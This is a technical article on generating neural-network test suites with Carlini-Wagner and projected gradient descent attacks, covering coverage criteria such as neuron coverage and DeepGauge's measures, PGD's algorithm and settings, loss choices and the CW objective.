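# Testing neural networks with Carlini-Wagner and projected gradient descent attacks

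## What attack-generated tests are and what they are used to judge

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are algorithms that start from an input a neural network classifies correctly and search for a slight change that makes the network misclassify it. Both came out of research on machine-learning security, which is concerned with adversaries who tamper with inputs. Software engineers later adopted them to produce test inputs in bulk, and a set of these inputs is called an attack-generated suite. Natural test inputs are unaltered data from the world. The usual example is the images that a developer holds back from training.

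Networks are commonly judged by their accuracy on held-out images, but Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, warn that this measure may overestimate performance. One reason is that test sets can miss rare situations. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, cite a Tesla on autopilot that hit a trailer because the system failed to recognise something white against a brightly lit sky, a case missing from the company's test set. An attack lets a tester search for failures. Newer networks still have the weakness that attacks exploit. *TestifAI* (2026), which introduces a framework for testing networks under several kinds of change at once, calls deep learning models "notoriously sensitive" to altered inputs.

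### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels enters the network as a list of 784 numbers, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale to lie between 0 and 1. The numbers pass through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it. The network then produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which can serve as probabilities. For an input x with logits Z(x), the network's output is F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), and its label is the class with the largest value.

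Suppose a network can answer 3, 8 or 5, and an image of a 3 produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network answers 3. The loss measures how badly this output fits the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so the loss here is 0.17. If a change to the image moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the probability of a 3 drops to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05 and the answer becomes 8.

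An attack keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss. The attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel and gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. A tester with access to the weights can compute this gradient with the same backward pass used in training. PGD changes the image in small steps that raise the loss, keeping it within a fixed neighbourhood of the original, while CW searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

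### Adversarial examples

An attack starts from a seed input and changes it by a perturbation, written delta. An adversarial example is a perturbed input that the network gets wrong even though its correct label has not changed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported such inputs for image classifiers and presented them as puzzling, because a network that does well on new images should not fail on images that look identical to them. The paper's tentative explanation was that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so a test set hardly ever contains one, but that they lie close to virtually every test image.

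Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simpler account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. Raising each pixel by epsilon where its weight is positive, and lowering it by epsilon where its weight is negative, increases the sum by epsilon × m × n. With weights of average size 0.05 and shifts of only 0.1, changing ten pixels increases the sum by 0.05, but changing all 784 pixels of a small digit image increases it by 3.92. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for this to work. They supported this with a one-step attack that shifts each pixel by epsilon in the direction of the gradient's sign. At an epsilon of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence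 of 97.6%.

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because random shifts mostly cancel out in the weighted sum, and the noise often has essentially no effect on the network.

"Small" needs a measure. Two are common in this literature:

- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel.
- The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

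L-infinity and L2 distances rank changes differently. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1.0 on both. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 therefore permits the faint change to the whole image and forbids the single white pixel. An L2 limit of 1.5 does the opposite. Epsilon, the largest perturbation a test may contain, can be interpreted only if the tester states the distance and the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance perfectly measures what people perceive as similar, and they decline to say which is best.

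### The borrowed label

A test consists of an input and a way of telling whether the output is right. For ordinary software, the expected output usually follows from a specification. Nobody can write a specification for "photograph of a dog", so a person has to look at each picture and label it, at a cost Pei and colleagues describe as prohibitive. In some fields looking isn't enough, and even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program file is malicious without running it. Testers call the difficulty of determining the right output the oracle problem.

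An attack-generated test takes its expected answer from the input it was made from. As Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, the generator slightly alters an input whose label is known, and the label is assumed to stay correct. If the original image was a 3, the altered image counts as a 3, and any other answer counts as a failure. Goodfellow and colleagues, who used such images for training, described this as replacing the human labeller with a heuristic one that "copies labels from nearby points". Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, trace the idea to metamorphic testing, an older technique in which the tester checks a relation between two outputs because the correct value of either is unknown. Here the relation is that inputs that people find similar should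 get similar outputs.

The assumption is almost indisputable for the smallest changes. Many digital images store each pixel in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences below that precision. For larger changes, the assumption depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues defend their much larger epsilon of 0.25 by arguing that nearly every pixel in a handwritten digit is either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The same shift in a photograph might hide whatever the label refers to. Pei and colleagues accordingly considered adversarial images inherently restricted, because either the changes must stay invisible or a person must check the results. An input is valid if it still belongs to the task and has a known correct label, and an attack alone guarantees neither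 property.

The seed also matters, because if the network already misclassifies it, a perturbation of zero counts as a success. Carlini and Wagner note that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, the easiest attack needs no change in 20% of cases. Many testers therefore attack only seeds that the network classifies correctly.

### Network, suite and criterion

Attack results can be used to judge three things: the network, the test suite, and the coverage criterion. A coverage criterion is a rule that scores how much of a network's internal behaviour a suite exercises.

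To judge a network, a tester fixes the seeds, the attack and epsilon, then measures robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack. If a network classifies 90 of 100 seeds correctly and the attack breaks 40 of those 90, robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is 44% if measured over the 90 correctly classified seeds and 40% if measured over all 100, so a report has to state which denominator it uses. The measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because another attack might break some of the 50 remaining images. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with proving a lower bound, which is sound but much harder. They also showed that a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks found adversarial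 examples for every image they tried.

Judging a test suite means keeping the network fixed and comparing sets of inputs. Counting failures is too crude a measure, because an attack can supply a suite that scores highly by making the network fail on nearly every input, yet a thousand failures may share one cause. Mzoughi and colleagues score test generators on naturalness, diversity and efficiency as well as on the failures they reveal. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, also assess whether a suite skews the network's outputs towards a few answers.

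To judge a criterion, a tester needs at least two test suites whose order of quality has been established independently, and checks whether the criterion ranks them in that order. An attack is a convenient way to get two such suites, one of images that the network mostly gets right and one that contains many known failures. A higher score for the second suite counts in the criterion's favour. This reasoning depends on the assumed order being correct. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise an influential evaluation for assuming that a more diverse suite must have higher coverage.

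A 95% attack success rate could mean that the network is fragile or that the test suite is effective, depending on which of the two was held fixed. Coverage can be misread in a similar way. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) suggests that developers use coverage to choose among test sets, which is its normal purpose, and also to choose between models trained for the same task, favouring the one with high coverage on most metrics. The paper's own measurements show the risk of comparing models this way. On the same 10,000 digit images, at a strict threshold, LeNet-4 reached 59% neuron coverage and LeNet-1 only 24%, yet LeNet-1 was slightly more accurate (90.6% against 89.9%). At the loosest threshold, LeNet-1 had the higher coverage.

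### Neuron coverage and its successors

Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold t. For a suite T and a set of neurons N:

NC(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / |N|

The formula in *DeepXplore* has a "for all" sign where this one has "at least one". Read literally, it would count only neurons that every test activates, but the paper's description of its experiments makes clear that activation by one test is enough. Pei and colleagues modelled the measure on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a suite executes. Code coverage itself is useless here because, in every network they tried, ten randomly picked test inputs executed 100% of the code but activated at most 34% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

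Before comparing outputs with the threshold, Pei and colleagues rescale them within each layer, so that the least active neuron gets 0 and the most active gets 1. The table shows raw outputs, followed by rescaled outputs in brackets, for an invented layer of five neurons and two test inputs.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 (0) | 2 (0.125) | 3 (0.25) | 4 (0.375) | 9 (1) |
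| Input B | 8 (1) | 2 (0.25) | 4 (0.5) | 0 (0) | 3 (0.375) |

With input A alone, four of the five neurons exceed a threshold of 0, so coverage is 80%. Only neuron 5 exceeds a threshold of 0.75, so coverage there is 20%. With input B added, neuron 1 exceeds both thresholds, and coverage rises to 100% and 40%. Harel-Canada and colleagues draw a similar network but count its output neuron as a sixth, which changes the 80% and 20% to 67% and 17%. The threshold matters as much in real networks. For LeNet-1, Usman and colleagues measured 100% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 23.8% at 0.75, using the same network and images.

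Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, objected to both the common threshold and the rescaling. Neurons differ widely in their normal output, so one threshold is trivial for some and out of reach for others. And because the rescaling starts afresh with each image, a value of 0.3 for one image does not mean the same as 0.3 for another. Their alternative is to run the training data through the network, record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, and define coverage by that range:

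- *k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts each neuron's range into k equal sections and reports the share of all sections that the suite reaches.
- Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) looks outside the range. Each neuron has two outer regions, one below its recorded minimum and one above its maximum, and NBC is the share of these regions that the suite reaches.
- Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the regions above the maximum.

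If a neuron's outputs on the training data range from 0 to 10, four tests might produce outputs of 2.5, 2.7, 7.1 and 12. With k = 10, these tests reach two of the ten sections of that range, so the neuron's KMNC is 20%. The output of 12 lies above the range, so the tests also reach one of the two outer regions, for an NBC of 50%, and the single upper region, for a SNAC of 100%.

Surprise coverage, introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2018, gives each whole input a single surprise value. It records the outputs of many neurons for that input as a list and measures how far the list departs from those produced by the training data. One version estimates how likely the list is, given the training data. The other, for classifiers, finds the nearest training example of the predicted class, then divides the input's distance to that example by the example's distance to its nearest neighbour in any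 other class. The tester splits the range from 0 to a chosen upper limit into equal buckets, and surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one input. The limit is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum, and very high values can come from inputs that are not useful tests, such as a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs.

### From DeepXplore to CW and PGD suites

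*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage in 2017, together with a test generator that did not rely on the original image's label. It took several networks trained for the same task and changed an image until one network disagreed with the rest, while also increasing the output of neurons that no test had yet activated. It used disagreement in place of a known correct answer, so it needed several networks and missed any error they all shared. The study used adversarial images only for comparison, and *DeepXplore*'s inputs achieved 33.2% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of adversarial images.

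A year later *DeepGauge* gave attacks a different part, as a means of trying out criteria. Ma and colleagues ran four attacks on digit classifiers, CW among them but not PGD, and added the 10,000 images from each attack to the 10,000 original test images. For LeNet-4 the coverage figures, in per cent, were:

| Criterion | Original images | With one-step gradient images | With iterated gradient images | With saliency-map images | With CW images |
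|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC (k = 10,000) | 39.7 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 50.1 |
| NBC | 9.1 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 16.2 | 10.5 |
| SNAC | 13.5 | 16.2 | 18.9 | 27.7 | 13.5 |

Plain neuron coverage barely changed in any setting. Ma and colleagues concluded that their criteria capture a difference between ordinary and adversarial inputs that neuron coverage misses, and that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects.

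The experiment's design supports a weaker conclusion. The criteria in the table cannot fall when a suite grows, so 20,000 images were bound to score at least as high as the 10,000 they included. The experiment did not include a comparison suite with 10,000 additional images that the network classifies correctly, so part of each rise may come from the added images being new rather than from the network misclassifying them. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, made such a comparison on language models and found that erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than noisy ones. Adding CW images also left SNAC unchanged, which Ma and colleagues attributed to the small size of CW's perturbations, so a criterion can fail to respond to inputs that defeat the network.

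Attacks became a routine source of tests. *RobOT* (2021), a paper on testing for robustness, listed CW and PGD among the attacks that multiple works had used to generate test cases. PGD owed much of its standing to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which argued from extensive restarts that other attacks relying on the same gradients would rarely do much better. Harel-Canada and colleagues chose CW and PGD because both were widely used in machine learning. They compared generating tests this way to fuzzing, in which testers feed a program mutated inputs until something breaks. Their study produced 2,095 suites and more than 200,000 images from the two attacks, which they used to examine whether suites with higher neuron coverage are better.

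## Generating tests with projected gradient descent

PGD is what Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, call a fixed-budget attack: the tester sets epsilon in advance, and the attack looks for the most damaging input within that limit. For a seed x with correct label y and a network with weights θ, PGD tries to solve this problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ whose L-infinity size is at most ε

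The tester wants the network to give a wrong answer, and uses the loss L as a proxy. An answer is either right or wrong, so it provides no gradient to follow, while the loss changes gradually with the pixels.

Mądry and colleagues put this maximisation inside a larger problem, known as the min-max formulation:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is to attack a given network. The outer part is to choose weights that keep the average worst-case loss low, which developers try to do through adversarial training, by training the network on attacked images. A tester needs only the inner part. Nobody can solve it exactly for a typical deep network, because the loss has many local maxima, so PGD returns the best point it finds.

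### From one step to many

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies their linear argument to the loss. It treats the loss as a straight slope around the seed, with the entries of the gradient as the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This takes one backward pass. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives the most damaging perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and the method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at an epsilon of 0.25.

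In a deep network the gradient changes between the seed and the edge of the permitted region, so the best direction at the seed may be a poor one further out. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. They compared this iterated attack with a single step on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. The single step halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest epsilon, 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Raising epsilon barely lowered accuracy further until it passed 32, when the attack also began making the pictures unrecognisable to people. At epsilons below 48, the iterated attack fooled the network more often than the single step did, and with finer changes.

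Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM was designed for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises against using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation. The paper also describes Kurakin and colleagues' iterated method as nearly identical to PGD, which adds a random start.

### The algorithm

For the L-infinity distance and pixels between 0 and 1, PGD runs as follows:

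1. **Random start.** Add to each pixel of the seed a random amount between −ε and +ε.
2. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. **Step.** Raise each pixel by α where its gradient is positive and lower it by α where its gradient is negative.
4. **Projection.** If a pixel is now more than ε away from its value in the seed, move it back to exactly ε away.
5. **Clipping.** Set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. (The random start needs this too.)
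6. **Repetition.** Go back to the gradient computation until the chosen number of steps is complete.
7. **Restarts.** Run the whole procedure again from new random starts and keep the most damaging image.

Steps 2 to 5 fit in one line, where Π stands for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ) )

Suppose a pixel is 0.98 in the seed and epsilon is 0.03. If a step would raise it to 1.02, the projection lowers it to 1.01 and the clipping then lowers it to 1.00. If a step would lower it to 0.94, the projection raises it to 0.95 and the clipping leaves it unchanged.

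The name is slightly misleading because the attack increases the loss, so it is descent only on the negative of the loss. The sign step discards the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. This suits an L-infinity limit, which limits each pixel's change separately. For an L2 limit, the tester divides the gradient by its L2 length before multiplying by α, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

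Projected gradient descent is deterministic after its random start, so every run started from the seed image itself would give the same result. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues report that at least 10 random starting points have worked well in earlier research.

### A three-pixel example

Suppose an image has three pixels a, b and c, and the network chooses between two classes. The margin, the correct class's logit minus the other's, is

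2a − b + c − 0.9

and the network is right as long as the margin is positive. For the seed (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) the margin is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4. With two classes the cross-entropy loss rises whenever the margin falls, so PGD lowers a, raises b and lowers c. A change of size s in every pixel lowers the margin by 2s + s + s = 4s. Starting at the seed, to keep the arithmetic simple, with α = 0.04 and ε = 0.12, the attack proceeds like this:

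| Steps taken | Image | Margin | Probability of correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.40, 0.50) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.44, 0.46) | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48, 0.42) | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 3 | (0.48, 0.52, 0.38) | −0.08 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The third step produces a wrong answer, so the network fails the test at an epsilon of 0.12. At an epsilon of 0.09, the first two steps are the same, but the third would move each pixel 0.12 away from the seed. The projection limits the change to 0.09, which gives (0.51, 0.49, 0.41) and a margin of 0.04. The network passes, and further steps end at the same point.

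In this example, passing the test proves that no perturbation within 0.09 causes an error, because the margin is linear and such a perturbation can lower it by at most 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. FGSM would have reached the same two end points in one step. A deep network's margin is nonlinear, so a pass means only that this search found no error.

In this example, an epsilon just over 0.10 would have been enough to cause the error, but PGD used the whole 0.12. This is typical of an attack that keeps raising the loss, so the images in a PGD suite tend to lie near the edge of what the tester allowed. The number of steps also has to match the step size. If the random start had been (0.72, 0.28, 0.62), the corner furthest from the error, three steps would only have brought the image back to the seed, with its margin of 0.4, and reaching the error would have taken six steps in total.

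### The loss landscape and the first-order conjecture

Because PGD only moves to increase the loss, it can get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters in practice, using images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each of five examples, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the permitted region and ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both an ordinarily trained network and one trained against PGD.

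On each network, the final losses for a given image were close together, with no outliers. They were much lower on the network trained against PGD. The runs' end points were about as far apart as randomly chosen points, in directions nearly at right angles, so the runs had not all found the same peak. Between two peaks the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. The region around an image therefore seemed to contain many separate peaks of similar height.

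Because a huge number of PGD runs from different starting points all reached about the same loss, Mądry and colleagues inferred that other attacks using only gradients of the loss should not reach a much higher one. Such attacks are called first-order because they use first derivatives. On this view, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. As further support, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against PGD also resisted a range of other attacks.

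They presented this as a conjecture and acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Random restarts are a weak way to rule out such peaks. If one start in a million leads to a higher peak, 100,000 starts will miss it about 90% of the time. Every restart also begins from a random point, and a different attack might choose better starting points.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) built such an attack in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*. It computes bounds on the network's outputs over a whole neighbourhood of the current image, follows the slope of those bounds to a promising area, and runs ordinary PGD from there. They repeated the test on two images of digits, with 100,000 starts. Plain PGD never produced an error, and its final losses were as tightly clustered as Mądry and colleagues had reported, but the new attack produced more than 50,000 errors. Wang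 and colleagues had chosen the two images from those where PGD failed and their attack succeeded, so the result shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. A comparison on 1,024 randomly selected test images gives a better idea. Given equal time, PGD succeeded on 39.2% of the images and the new attack on 56.2% for one network, and the rates for another network were 34.4% and 44.4%.

Strictly, the new attack uses gradients of output bounds as well as gradients of the loss, so a defender of the conjecture could say that it falls outside the stated class. This hardly matters for a tester, because the higher loss maxima were within epsilon and PGD could reach them from a suitable start, yet the tightly clustered losses had not indicated that they existed.

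Theory gives only limited support for using PGD. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that projected gradient ascent quickly gets close to a local maximum with high probability, but a local maximum may still be far below the highest one. Their proof covers a two-layer network with random, untrained weights under a small L2 limit. It also requires the number of hidden neurons to grow as the number of pixels to the power 2.5, which for a 784-pixel digit is about 17 million, up to a constant factor. PGD is the default attack mainly because it has worked well in practice. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it arguably the most widely used and powerful first-order attack.

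### Targeted attacks and the choice of loss

The version described so far is untargeted, so any misclassification counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the tester chooses a wrong class t and the attack lowers the loss for that class, so the update subtracts the sign of the gradient of L(θ, x, t). Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks to find more informative errors on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. They targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for each image, which produced errors such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

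Running one targeted attack per wrong class can find more errors than an untargeted attack, even though an untargeted attack accepts every error that a targeted one does. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) showed this in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, using an input of a single number. In a version of their example with invented values, δ ranges from −1 to 1. Wrong class 1 trails the correct class by 1 − 0.8δ, and wrong class 2 trails it by 1 + 1.2δ. Only class 2 can overtake the correct class, which it leads by 0.2 at δ = −1. But when an untargeted attack starts above zero, class 1 is the closer rival, so the attack moves toward δ = 1 and ends with class 1 still 0.2 behind. Half of all random starts fail this way, so two random starts succeed only 75% of the time, whereas two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed.

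Gowal and colleagues proved that for a linear model, one run targeting each wrong class always finds the optimal attack. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, where results varied. With the same number of gradient computations, targeting every wrong class reduced the accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks to 44.05%, while untargeted PGD reduced it to 44.51%. On their MNIST network, untargeted PGD was slightly stronger. The choice can also affect comparisons between networks. On ImageNet, a network with extra noise-removing layers looked more robust than a standard one under untargeted PGD, but the two looked equally robust under the targeted runs.

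The tester also has to choose a loss. One weakness of cross-entropy as a guide to errors is that, with three or more classes, a wrong answer can have a lower loss than a right one. If the correct class has a probability of 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the network is right and the loss is 0.92. If the correct class has a probability of 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, the network is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80.

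The second weakness is that the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the network becomes confident, as Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. For example, multiplying logits of 4, 2 and 1 by 100 leaves the network's prediction unchanged, but the probability of the second most likely class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, and PGD cannot change the image. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network resists an attack only because its gradients are useless.

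Many testers replace cross-entropy with a margin loss, which is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. It is positive exactly when the network is wrong, and its gradient with respect to the logits does not shrink as the network becomes more confident. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2. Carlini and Wagner proposed a similar loss, so papers often call it the CW loss. Croce and Hein add a version divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which gives −2/3 in this example and stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by 100. Across 43 networks, their most reliable fixed-step variant of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with the divided version. Cross-entropy therefore made the networks look over four percentage points more robust, on average, than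 either of the other losses did.

No loss function works best in every case. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Using both losses in the same run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 percentage points on average.

The name "CW loss" causes confusion in results tables. In Mądry and colleagues' tables, the rows marked "CW" are results for PGD with that loss under a fixed epsilon, not for the CW attack. *MemLoss* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, avoids the ambiguity by writing "PGD with CW loss".

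### Settings a tester must record

PGD can refer to many different tests, depending on the settings. The table below lists settings from five evaluations or training runs, including one on small pictures of clothing from Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). The last column is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, which is the most that the steps can change a pixel's value.

| Source | Images | ε | Step size α | Steps | Random starts | Furthest travel |
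|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | none | 1.25 ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, training | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1 | 1.33 ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1 | 1.75 ε |
| Durgule | Clothing | 0.1 and 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 3 | 5 ε |
| *MemLoss* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.01 | 40 | 5 | 12.75 ε |

A pixel that starts at one edge of the permitted range must move a total of 2ε to reach the other edge. Kurakin and colleagues started at the seed, which is only ε from each edge, so a total of 1.25ε was enough. In both of Mądry and colleagues' training set-ups, the steps added up to less than 2ε, so some pixels could not cross the whole range. Their stronger tests used up to 100 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

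A small step wastes computation, and a large one overshoots the peaks of the loss. Gowal and colleagues found that the popular combination of sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed α of about ε/10 fell short of the best achievable result on every dataset and network they tried. They suggest tuning the loss, step size and update rule with a single start, then using any remaining computation for restarts. Their initial configuration replaces the sign step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each pixel's step to its recent gradients, and cuts the step size tenfold halfway through and again at three quarters.

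Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. With cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32 of the 43 networks tested. Two versions of Auto-PGD are part of AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular benchmark.

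Testers also differ in which image they keep. Some programs return the image from the last step, even if an earlier one was more damaging. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs five restarts of ten steps at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, adds the one-step image, and keeps whichever candidate lowers the margin most. The rule matters even more for a test suite than for a single accuracy figure, because stopping at the first error gives images close to the decision boundary, while running to the end gives confident errors. Because PGD does not guarantee an error, the tester must also say whether the suite includes images that the network still classified correctly.

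Durgule used 3,000 correctly classified images per network and recorded the step at which each failure occurred. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy had similar loss curves but differed clearly in the number of steps before the first error. These counts are comparable only at the same ε and α. In the three-pixel example, the error occurred at the third step, but with α = 0.06 it would have occurred at the second.

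Two implementations of the same attack can perform differently even with nominally identical settings. *AttackBench* (2024), by Cinà and colleagues, tested 102 attacks and scored them by how close they came to the best result any of them achieved across a range of epsilons. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the loss. They also found five programming errors in the attacks' code.

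Printed formulas also need checking. Mądry and colleagues' update rule takes the gradient at the seed instead of at the current image. Carlini and Wagner's formula for the iterated attack applies the epsilon limit to each step rather than to the total change, so code that followed it literally would let the perturbation grow past epsilon.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask evaluators to report every setting and how they chose it. For PGD, a repeatable record contains:

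- the network's exact weights, the seeds, and whether the network classified them all correctly
- the distance, the pixel scale and epsilon
- the loss, and whether the attack was targeted, with the rule for choosing targets
- the update rule, the step size and any schedule for changing it
- the number of steps, the number of restarts and how each run started
- the rule for stopping and for choosing which image to keep
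- the software library, its version and the random seed

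## Generating tests with the Carlini-Wagner attack

Unlike PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack in its original form has no epsilon. It looks for the smallest change that makes the network wrong, however large that turns out to be. *AttackBench* calls attacks of this type minimum-norm attacks, "norm" being the mathematical term for the size of a change. For a seed x and a chosen wrong class t, CW tries to solve this problem:

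minimise ‖δ‖ over every δ for which the network assigns x + δ to class t and every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

The attack returns an image and a distance for each seed. Since the attack does not limit the size of the change, it should find an error for nearly every seed if it is working. A success rate well below 100% usually points to a fault in the attack or its settings. The distances are the informative result, because a tester can convert them into robust accuracy at any epsilon.

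### The objective

Since the network's answer provides no gradient, Carlini and Wagner replace the condition that it must be t with a penalty f, which is positive while some other class leads t, and add it to the squared L2 distance:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(largest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ)

The constant c sets the weight of the error f relative to the distance, and κ (kappa) sets how far the target class has to lead. Suppose the target is 8 and the logits for 3, 8 and 5 are 4, 2 and 1. Then f is 4 − 2 = 2. If a perturbation changes the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the difference becomes 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. With κ = 0, f stops at 0, so the attack can then improve only by reducing the distance. With κ = 1, f is −0.5 and can keep falling until 8 leads by 1. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main experiments.

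Carlini and Wagner also attacked each wrong class separately on the ten-class datasets, and considered an untargeted attack a faster but often less accurate way to do the same thing. For the untargeted version, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) gives the penalty as the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the wrong classes, again with a floor of −κ.

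### Keeping pixels in range

Where PGD clips pixels that leave the valid range, CW searches over a new variable w for each pixel and computes the pixel from it:

pixel = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so no value of w can produce an invalid pixel. A pixel of 0.6 corresponds to w = 0.203. Raising w to 3 gives 0.998, and raising it further only brings the pixel closer to 1. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner use a factor slightly larger than ½.

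Carlini and Wagner compared the change of variables with two kinds of clipping. Clipping the image after every step can disturb optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because it changes the image in a way the optimiser did not compute. With clipping inside the objective, a pixel that moves well past the limit can get stuck there because its gradient is zero. In practice, the choice made little difference with a good penalty. On MNIST with random targets, clipping after every step gave a slightly smaller average distance than the change of variables (3.41 against 3.47).

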